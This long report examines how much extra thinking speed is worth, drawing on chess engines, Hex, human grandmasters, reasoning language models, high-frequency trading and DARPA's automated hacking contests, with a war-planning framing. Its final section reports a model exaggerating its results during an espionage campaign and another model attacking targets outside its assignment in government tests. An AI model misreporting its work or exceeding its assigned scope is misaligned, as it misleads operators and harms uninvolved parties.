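Chess programmers can measure the effect of extra thinking time by having an engine (a chess program) play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has twice as much time. The copies are otherwise identical, so the difference in their results comes from thinking time. The same experiment can't be run on a real war, because nobody can refight the 2026 campaign against Iran with planners who have a thousand times as long to think.

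### The Elo formula

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they owe to the physicist Arpad Elo. Beginners rate below 1,000 and grandmasters above 2,500, but only the difference between two ratings matters for predicting a result. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the formula is:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so equal players each expect to score 0.5. According to Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a 400-point lead in Elo rating makes the stronger player ten times as likely to win as the weaker one, which gives an expected score of 10/11, or 91%.

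A speed-up of 1,000 times is almost exactly ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each doubling of thinking time is worth 50 Elo points, ten are worth 500, and the Elo formula gives the faster player an expected score of 95%. This estimate assumes that the tenth doubling helps as much as the first.

### What engines gain from each doubling

fastgm, in *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer chess forum, tested the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself in matches of 3,000 games. The shortest games gave each side about ten seconds, plus a tenth of a second per move.

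| Thinking time compared with the start | Points gained from the latest doubling | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 | 144 |
| 4 times | 133 | 277 |
| 8 times | 112 | 389 |
| 16 times | 101 | 490 |
| 32 times | 93 | 583 |
| 64 times | 73 | 656 |
| 128 times | 59 | 715 |
| 256 times | 51 | 766 |

Every doubling of thinking time helped, but the eighth helped about a third as much as the first. Later in *Doubling of time control*, another contributor fitted a curve to these results and estimated that the ninth doubling would add 33 points, the tenth 20 and the twelfth 7.

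So the value of a thousandfold speed-up depends on how long the slower side already has to think:

| Case | Gain from ten doublings | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 50 points each | 500 | 95% |
| Komodo, starting from ten-second games | about 820 | 99% |
| Komodo, starting from fastgm's slowest games | about 80 | 61% |

The last row relies entirely on the fitted curve, which has a built-in maximum. If the gain instead stopped shrinking at 51 points, a thousandfold speed-up over the slowest games would still produce a score of 95%. The matches don't show which is closer to the truth, but they do show that extra time helps most when a player has very little.

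Other engines also gain less from extra thinking time in slower games. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish chess engine's wiki, reports that eight times as much thinking time gained 218 points in one-minute games. The results for ten-second games imply a gain of 393. In *How much stronger is Komodo now, compared to its TCEC season 9 version?*, Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team estimated that a doubling was worth 80 points in fast games but perhaps 40 at the pace of a computer championship.

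Draws account for part of the decline in the gain from each doubling of thinking time. In the one-minute match, the copy of Stockfish with eight times as much time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. If we ignore the draws, its lead is 820 Elo points instead of 218. A contributor to *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* found that the gain per doubling shrinks much less when draws are left out. Which figure matters depends on what the slower side needs. The copy with less time almost never won, but it avoided defeat in 44% of the games, which might be enough for a defender who only has to survive.

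Measured rating differences also depend on the openings used. When two versions of Stockfish released about three years apart played one-minute games with equal time, the newer one was 72 points stronger from balanced openings and 164 points stronger from openings that favoured one side. One regular on the forum, who had predicted a general ceiling for engine ratings, withdrew the prediction in 2020 and said he would no longer talk about a typical gain per doubling because it depended on too many conditions.

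The older version could make up for its weaker play with more time, but it needed about 6 times as much as the newer one in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. As extra time becomes less useful, a player needs more of it to make up for weaker judgment. This matters for a speed superintelligence, which has extra time but only human-level judgment.

Stockfish also allows a rare direct comparison of serial and parallel thinking. Giving one processor thread eight times as long, which is equivalent to making it eight times faster, gained 218 points. Running eight threads at once gained 179, about four-fifths as much, though this is for chess search, where the work divides unusually well.

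### Harder games leave more room

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. A larger board makes Hex harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself.

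Between the level of random play and the level of perfect play, ten times as much computing in training added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice as much as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones noticed that a very simple contest gives the same result. Let each player draw random numbers, one for each unit of computing, and let the highest number win. A player with *k* times as many draws wins with probability:

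*k ÷ (k + 1)*

If one player has *k* times as many draws as the other, its odds of winning are *k* to 1. It wins two-thirds of the time when *k* is 2 and 99.9% of the time when *k* is 1,000. Every doubling adds 120 Elo points, however many came before. Jones accepted that the match with Hex might be a coincidence. If it isn't, a program may improve mainly by sampling more strategies and picking the best one.

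Extra thinking time stops helping a Hex program once it plays perfectly, as Jones's best programs did even on the 9×9 board. Each extra row and column widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 rating points and multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. A thousandfold speed-up would be useless in noughts and crosses, which any adult can play perfectly, but could be worth a great deal in a game that nobody plays well. Planning a war is probably closer to a game that nobody plays well, though there is no rating scale for measuring skill at it.

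Training is more like years of practice than like thinking for a long time before a move. Jones tested the effect of longer thinking separately by letting trained programs examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. Each program improved a lot at first and then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to his data for one program and accurately extrapolated the gains from larger searches. Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much searching. A fast mind might therefore do better to spend some of its subjective time practising before the conflict.

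### Grandmasters in a hurry

Human players also play worse when they have less time. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the same 20 grandmasters in slow games, with about three minutes a move, and blitz games, with 7.5 seconds a move. They used an engine to measure how far each move fell short of the best one, in pawns. The average loss per move was 0.20 in the slow games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

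Three minutes is 24 times as long as 7.5 seconds, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling reduced the loss by about 13%. If that rate held, a grandmaster who thought for 50 hours per move, a thousand times longer than three minutes, would lose only about 0.05 pawns per move. The engine results suggest the improvement would slow down well before that point.

Psychologists disagree about how much experts rely on deliberation. Vidulich and Tsang describe a study by Burns in which chess players' ranks in blitz tournaments accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rankings by ordinary rating, so most of the difference in skill was visible even when players had only five minutes for a whole game. Another study, by Moxley and colleagues, gave players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. In easy positions, the stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned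 73% of the time. In difficult positions they did so only 22% of the time, and their final choices were better than their first ideas. Extra thought apparently helps most when a situation is unfamiliar or complicated, which is also where the well-trained reflexes Boyd described are weakest.

A much larger study seems to contradict this. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that the moves they spent longest on were less likely to be the best ones. In slow games, each extra minute went with a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of finding the engine's preferred move. This held when comparing moves by the same player in the same game.

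But players choose how long to spend on each move, and they spend longest on the ones that confuse them. Difficulty probably causes both the delay and the mistake, as Sunde and colleagues also suggest. In the grandmaster study, by contrast, the tournament rules decided how much time players had. Sunde and colleagues found a benefit from time too, since players with more left on the clock tended to choose better moves. Anyone who studies real commanders will have to separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty, because the orders that take a headquarters longest may be ones it would have got wrong however much time it had.

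### When language models think for longer

Language models can spend more computation on a question by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to do this, got better at competition mathematics as it used more computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the improvement looks steady only because the chart of these results shows computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount used.

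Suppose each tenfold increase in computation raises a model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. A thousandfold increase then raises it by 45 points. Going from 1,000 times the original amount to 2,000 adds only 4.5 more, although it takes as much computation as everything before it. This pattern can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models very easy questions with distracting details added. Typically, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the researchers asked it to reason for longer. In their written reasoning,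 models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, seemed to do much worse when it reasoned for longer. Gema and colleagues had it answer each question five times and compared its shortest answers with its longest. With five distractions in the question, accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. But the researchers hadn't set the length of R1's answers, so the long ones may be those where it was already having trouble, as with the chess players. When the researchers requested particular amounts of reasoning, the drop disappeared. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself reduced accuracy.

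Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy for every model or on every task. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distractions were code snippets and the researchers set how much it reasoned. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Training can change how much a model gains from thinking. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and a model with standard training did not clearly benefit from longer reasoning. After a new kind of training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%.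 When the training also penalised unnecessary reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, about one sentence. A human-like mind running a thousand times faster might also need to learn when to stop thinking.

Gema and colleagues also had models predict grades. Some started with a sensible guess, then shifted as they reasoned to a plausible factor that had little to do with the grades. Giving them a few examples with the correct answers largely solved the problem. The models had lacked information, and reasoning longer without it made their predictions worse.

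### The road that nobody has seen

Thinking fast is an unusually large advantage in chess because nothing on the board is hidden. A player who could think for long enough would find the best move without learning any new facts. Commanders, however, often need information that no one on their side has seen.

Suppose a convoy has to reach a town by either the north road or the south road, and the enemy blew up a bridge on one of them during the night. The open road takes four hours, and a convoy that picks the blocked one loses another six turning back. Based on reports, the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that the north road is open. A scout could find out for certain in an hour.

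*leave now by the north road: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 hours on average*

*wait for the scout: 1 + 4 = 5 hours*

In general, waiting for the scout saves time if:

*s < (1 − p) × c*

Here *s* is the time the scout needs, *p* is the chance that the planner's best guess is right, and *c* is the time lost by guessing wrong. In this case, the scout is worth waiting for if the trip takes less than 2.4 hours.

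A planner that thought a thousand times faster would have almost six weeks of subjective time before the scout returned. If yesterday's photographs showed soldiers unloading explosives near the southern bridge, it would probably notice, even if a busy human staff had missed them. Spotting this might raise *p* to 90%. Leaving at once would then take 4.6 hours on average, and the convoy would do better not to wait.

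But if the photographs show nothing unusual at either bridge, the planner can study them for six weeks and *p* will still be 60%. For a planner that thinks a million times faster, *p* would still be 60% after more than a century of subjective time.

The fast planner could still use the wait to prepare orders for both roads. If the roads divide only after the first hour's drive, it could also send the convoy off at once and have the scout report at the fork, which would cut the total from five hours to four. But a competent human officer could have thought of this plan in five minutes.

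A slower enemy could exploit the planner's ignorance by tossing a coin to decide which of two bridges to blow up. The planner might know everything about the enemy commander's habits and still have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly until someone went to look at the bridges.

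## High-frequency trading: a contest decided in microseconds

When news changes what a share is worth, the first firm to reach the stock exchange can profit at the expense of slower ones, even if it is only a few millionths of a second ahead. High-frequency trading firms compete for these profits all day, using programs that trade without a person approving each order. Exchanges record who came first and by how much, so researchers can measure the value of speed far more precisely than they can in a war.

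### Picking off a stale price

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A market maker is a firm that posts both prices and hopes to earn the spread by buying from some investors and selling to others. Under a rule called price-time priority, the offer with the best price trades first, and if several offers have the same price, the oldest trades first.

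The exchange's computer processes messages about a share one at a time. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that one firm's message must therefore come first, even if many firms see the same news at the same instant and react equally quickly.

Suppose a market maker bids 999p for a share and asks 1,001p, for up to 1,000 shares. The price of American share futures then jumps in Chicago, and every fast firm's program calculates that the London share is now worth 1,003p. The market maker sends a message to cancel the stale 1,001p offer, and four other firms send orders to buy. If one of the orders arrives before the cancellation, its sender gets 1,000 shares for 2p less than each is worth, and the market maker loses £20. Otherwise, nobody gains or loses. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

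The market maker understood the news as well as the snipers did, so it can't avoid these losses by understanding the market better. But it can recover them from ordinary investors through the spread. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, analysed this kind of market, and a simplified version of their model gives:

*i × h = j × (J − h)*

Here *h* is half the spread, which is what an ordinary investor pays to trade immediately. Ordinary investors trade *i* times a minute, and the share's value jumps *j* times a minute by an amount *J*. The left side is the market maker's income per share from ordinary investors, and the right side is the total prize in the races. With two ordinary trades a minute and one jump of 3p, *h* is 1p, as in the example.

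If all five firms are equally fast, the market maker wins one race in five. Each minute it earns 2p per share from investors and loses an average of 1.6p to snipers, which leaves 0.4p. Each sniper also averages 0.4p, a fifth of the 2p prize, so no firm would do better by switching roles. The formula doesn't include the number of firms or their speed, so if every firm halved its reaction time, investors would pay the same spread and the firms would gain nothing from their new equipment.

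### An arms race with no finish

Budish and colleagues found evidence of this in prices recorded to the millisecond. Futures on the 500 largest American companies trade in Chicago, and funds that hold the same companies' shares trade in and around New York. At the timescales people notice, the two prices move together. Over a few milliseconds they don't, because one moves before the other. The typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate that exploiting the gap in this one pair was worth about $75 million a year.

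*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the race for speed to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy speed to avoid falling behind, but once they all have, none is ahead. Firms have built microwave links between cities and rented space on the roofs of exchanges. By 2012 one company was launching a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 billionths of a second.

Exchanges profit from the race because they sell the fastest connections. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) gives this income as the reason exchanges haven't adopted reforms such as batch auctions, which would process orders in groups instead of one by one.

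### Counting the races in London

Most market data record only the messages that changed the order book, so they leave out firms whose messages arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues used the legal powers of Britain's financial regulator to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange on 43 days between August and October 2015. The 2.2 billion messages covered Britain's 350 largest listed companies and included the exchange's notices of failed orders and cancellations.

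They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offers in the same share, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). If messages had arrived at random, shares in a typical large company would have had one or two near-coincidences a day. Instead, those shares had 537 races a day, about one a minute.

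The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, the time a signal takes to travel one or two kilometres through optical fibre. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would experience that margin as 5 to 10 seconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

Races in the average large company's shares lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading by value. Six firms won 82% of the races. The most successful firm won 21% and was the first loser in another 18%, so the leading firms often beat one another.

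The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races added up to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The global figure is much less certain than the race counts because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange. They also estimated that eliminating the races would reduce what investors pay in spreads by 17%, with estimates from 7% to 42% depending mostly on how close together messages had to be to count as a race.

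Newer studies find similar contests elsewhere, though with less complete data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures trading in Chicago and finds orders reaching the exchange microseconds apart. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data can't confirm this because they leave out failed attempts.

Cryptocurrency traders have been getting faster too. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the first two steps of a type of arbitrage on the exchange Binance. For one common version, the delay with the most trading fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, barely enough time for a message to travel to the exchange and back. Profits per sequence of trades also fell, unlike the steady profits in the Chicago futures data, so competition may sometimes reduce how much traders earn.

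### Price moves too fast for people to see

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; later journal version 2013) reports 18,520 sudden moves in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. One of the crashes illustrated in the paper took 25 milliseconds.

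Johnson and colleagues found that price crashes and spikes lasting more than a second followed a power law, a regular pattern in which large moves are rarer than small ones. The pattern broke down when they included shorter events. This change began at about 950 milliseconds for upward spikes and 650 for crashes, which is about how long a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that people can no longer influence prices at these speeds, leaving only machines in the market.

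They also offered a theory of why such a market would be unstable. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price movements and uses whichever of its strategies has recently worked best. There are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small, and many traders end up with the same strategy and buy or sell together. Price swings grow with the square root of the number of traders when strategies outnumber traders, but in direct proportion to the number of traders when traders greatly outnumber strategies. For 10,000 traders, a typical swing is at most 100 units in the first case, but at least 1,440 if they all share 16 strategies.

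The model shows how crowding could cause these events, but the price data don't identify who was trading. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) later pointed to a simpler cause. It found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of events. If the order book has 100 shares on offer at 1,001p and the next ones at 1,010p, an order to buy 200 shares will push the price up by 0.9%, even if no other trader reacts.

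Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two later years. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 492 of the 2021 events happened on one day during the short squeeze of January 2021, when investors who had bet against certain shares had to buy them back. Spreads tended to widen before an event, and the biggest jumps tended to involve little trading. They think events usually happen because traders cancel offers and too few remain, regardless of whether those traders are people or programs. Their evidence weakens the theory that machines set each other off, but it doesn't rule out fast programs having a part, because the data don't show who cancelled the offers.

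Whatever the cause, these events do limited damage. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen happen each day in the American market, each directly affecting a single share, and that many traders have stopped tracking them. Someone who isn't trading during that second has nothing to respond to. But Braun and colleagues found that prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades in fewer than 40% of cases.

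### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's own trading system lost the company more than $460 million without any action by an opponent. Knight handled about 10% of trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains what went wrong.

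Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading opened on 1 August, that signal started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because the code Knight had moved no longer stopped it.

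Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

Starting at 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The technology team then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to send unwanted orders as well.

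Knight's staff had enough time in those 45 minutes to disconnect the computer, but they didn't know what was happening and had no procedure telling them to disconnect first and investigate later. Because the computer traded so quickly, each minute of delay eventually cost about $10 million. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges and merged with another trading firm the following year.

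### Why slower investors stayed in the market

In a contest that depends only on arriving first, the slower side almost always loses. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study of dark pools, which are private trading venues, where high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades at out-of-date prices. Yet ordinary investors have not abandoned shares, because they lose very little to this latency arbitrage. At the London rate of about 0.005%, someone who buys £10,000 of shares loses about 50p.

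Most investors also make money from different information than the fastest firms use. A fund manager might visit a company's factories and conclude that its shares will rise by 5% over the next year. The fastest firms know seconds before she does that futures have moved in Chicago, but that doesn't tell them whether the factories are well run. Latency arbitrage costs her about a thousandth of her 5% gain.

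People whose business depended on reacting first did much worse. People on trading floors and at desks handled most trades into the early 2000s. By 2019, algorithms accounted for 92% of the volume of American share trading, according to figures that Henrichs and colleagues cite. Trading became cheaper over the same period, so the machines that replaced the floor traders benefited many investors.

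Even slow firms that post offers can survive by charging for the risk of being sniped. In the numerical example, a market maker that lost every race would earn 2p per share each minute from ordinary investors and lose 2p to snipers, breaking even before its other costs. In London, firms outside the top six provided 58% of the offers that other firms took in races. They could do this only because enough ordinary investors were paying the spread. If most trades were races, a slow firm would need a much wider spread and might find no customers.

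This evidence is limited because high-frequency programs use their speed to make simple decisions, not to spend months of subjective time studying a company. A machine that could react in microseconds and also judge factories better than the fund manager would compete with her at both timescales. Her different information protects her only as long as the machine can't get it or can't make better use of it.

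### What a war lacks

Exchanges put everyone in one queue and complete each trade almost instantly. Moving and taking effect therefore add almost nothing to the loop time, so saving a few microseconds can change the result. A ship's anti-missile gun is much closer to this than an armoured division, which takes far longer to move.

The exchange also limits what the winner can take. A market maker that offers 1,000 shares can lose money on only those shares, and it can offer fewer the next day. The sniper has to pay the agreed price and gains no power over the market maker's other assets or its staff. But an army that loses a race to a bridge may have its retreat cut off and lose everything on the wrong side of the river. It can't recover its losses by charging a third party, as a market maker does.

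Fast traders also need slower ones, because they profit from other people's offers and would have nothing to snipe if everyone else left. A general doesn't need his enemy to stay, and may want him to leave the field altogether.

Political contests differ in how closely they resemble a market. A ballot normally counts the same whether it is cast in the morning or the evening, so a party can't win an election by getting its supporters to vote first. A campaign that answers a rumour within a second may influence the first headlines, but its opponents usually have days or weeks to reply. Being first can matter much more in a coup. Whoever arrests the ministers and seizes the broadcasting station may prevent any reply, and no regulator limits how much power they can take.

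## Autonomous hacking and defence at machine speed

Hacking, like fast trading, requires almost nothing physical to move, but the victim can lose far more. A hospital that loses its records system may have to turn patients away for weeks.

On 4 August 2016 DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, the first hacking tournament in which all the players were machines. Seven of the 104 teams that entered reached the final, where they weren't allowed to help their machines. According to the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final lasted 9 hours 12 minutes. It had 96 rounds, so each took a little under six minutes on average.

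### How the machines scored points

Every machine received the same set of programs, which DARPA had commissioned for the contest so that nobody had analysed them before. It had to keep its own copies running, find and repair their flaws, and prove that it could exploit flaws in its rivals' copies. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, gives the score for each program in each round:

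*score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation*

Availability, from 0 to 1, measured whether the program still worked properly and efficiently. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation, the attack score, started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals the machine broke into. A machine could therefore earn up to 400 points for a program, but a machine that did nothing still earned 200, or 100 if a rival broke in.

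Repairing a program lost points because replacing it took it offline for a round. Suppose 20 rounds remain and we ignore attack scores. A perfect repair scores nothing in the first round and 200 points in each of the other 19, or 3,800. Leaving the flaw alone scores 4,000 points, minus 100 for every round in which a rival breaks in. The repair is worthwhile only if rivals would otherwise break in during more than two rounds. If the repair also lowers availability by 5%, it scores 3,610 points, and rivals would have to break in during at least four rounds to justify it.

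The length of a round also limited the value of speed. A machine that wrote a repair in one second had no advantage over one that took four minutes if both submitted their repairs in the same round.

### Why Mayhem won

The table combines Davidson's rankings with scores from fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, an analysis of DARPA's published data:

| Machine | Score | Security rank | Attack rank | Availability rank |
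|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million despite ranking second to last in both security and attack. It won mainly by keeping its programs working.

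Xandra had by far the best defensive record. According to Davidson, who worked on it, a rival got past its defences in only one program in one round. But its defences also lost it 13,441 points on programs that nobody ever broke into, and gained it 15,071 on the others, for a net gain of 1,630. These are Davidson's figures, which apparently compare each machine's defences with leaving the programs alone. Mayhem lost only 477 points on the first group and gained 8,849 on the second, for a net gain of 8,372. The other five machines lost more from defending than they gained.

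Mayhem did better partly because it often left flaws unrepaired. Brumley (2018), a co-founder of ForAllSecure, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that if a repair slowed a program by more than 5%, it might be better to keep running the flawed original. Mayhem tested several possible repairs for each flaw before selecting which, if any, to use.

Mayhem won even though it crashed more than halfway through the contest, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. In fuzyll's table, its scores from round 71 to round 94 are exactly those of a machine that did nothing. Xandra gained only about 2,000 points on Mayhem during the last 25 rounds.

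In fuzyll's estimate, a machine that did nothing for the whole contest would have scored 258,500 points and finished third, winning $750,000. The estimate may be too high, because repairs might have blocked some attacks that would have succeeded against untouched programs. Still, most of the machines seem to have lowered their own scores by reacting.

Speed did contribute to Mayhem's win. Mayhem earned 97% of its advantage over the do-nothing machine between rounds 7 and 25, in less than two hours. It built a lead before its rivals caught up, and then a breakdown stopped it from losing that lead through bad repairs.

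The machines could work quickly. An organiser quoted in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) described one that took no more than five minutes to find and repair a flaw in an unfamiliar program, which the organisers themselves hadn't known about. Davidson says the machines also repaired recreations of famous flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes. The real Heartbleed went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, according to DARPA (2016). But the machines had a small set of programs to search, all known to be likely to contain flaws, whereas Heartbleed was in one of a vast number of programs that people had little reason to suspect.

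### Mayhem against people

The next day Mayhem entered the human hacking tournament at DEF CON, a security conference. The organisers had adapted the tournament to the machine contest's format. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted that Mayhem would come last, though he thought automation might have an advantage in the first few minutes.

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The winners, PPP, scored 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem scored 73,368. *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), published by the organisers, LegitBS, reports that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. The small gap between the bottom two teams may understate the difference in skill, since every team earned points simply for keeping its programs running.

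Brumley could compare the two because he had also mentored PPP at Carnegie Mellon University. He describes a line of code that some of the team suspected was flawed but couldn't work out how to exploit. Mayhem worked it out in a fraction of a second because it could follow far more detail than a person. But people were better at deciding where to look, and they could invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem could only find the kinds of flaw its programmers had told it to look for.

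Extra time let an older chess engine match a newer one because it was already searching for good moves. But if Mayhem had been a million times faster, it would have searched more thoroughly for familiar flaws and still missed unfamiliar ones, because it lacked the skill to find them.

### A second contest, with language models

DARPA's next competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, let the machines use large language models. The seven finalists ran without human help for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. They searched 54 million lines of code from real software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

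The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%, though on different challenges.

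The scoring rewarded speed, but a correct repair submitted at the last minute still earned half as many points as an immediate one. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the systems' code and the competition's records, found that reliability and accuracy decided the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. The second-placed system, from Trail of Bits, scored 219.4 and showed no activity after the third of the contest's seven phases. Third-placed Theori stopped after the fourth phase and would have come second without a 16.3-point penalty for wrong submissions.

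Lacrosse, the system that finished last, generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. Another team's system was second best at finding flaws but earned hardly any points for repairs because of a bug in the part that submitted them.

Standard methods could find or repair about half the planted flaws under laboratory conditions, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. This is uncomfortably similar to the case of the do-nothing machine of 2016, although a system in 2025 would have had to find or repair some flaws.

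Checking the repairs still took people a long time. Zhang and colleagues had two AI tools repair the same flaws, at a total cost of $341. Independent reviewers then spent two person-weeks checking the results. They had to do this by hand because a repair can pass the automatic tests and still be wrong.

The AI Cyber Challenge is better evidence about software repair than about conflict, because the finalists didn't attack each other. It shows that by 2025 machines could quickly do much of the skilled work that Mayhem had done badly or not at all. Attackers also need to find flaws, so part of the improvement helps both sides.

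### AI systems as attackers

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

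Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so its operators had to check its claims. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and took ten days to work out its full extent, banning accounts as it found them. Its report contained few details that outsiders could check, and the percentages are Anthropic's own estimates.

More capable models followed. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in April 2026 that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. The test scored the model on steps completed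 rather than time taken, and nobody was defending the network. The result is evidence that machines have gained the skill Mayhem lacked, but it doesn't show how much faster than people they can attack a defended network.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a later test by the institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. A government using such a system against one opponent might unintentionally attack a neutral country as well.

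### How quickly attackers exploit a new flaw

When someone publishes a software flaw, attackers try to exploit it before everyone has fixed it. According to the *Methodology* of Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how quickly this happens, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to 68 days for those from 2021 and zero days for those from 2025.

The website groups flaws by the year in their CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published flaws. This makes attacks on flaws from recent years look faster than they are. When the website audited its figures on 11 May 2026, the longest possible gap between publication and first known attack was about four months for a flaw published that year and eight years for one from 2018.

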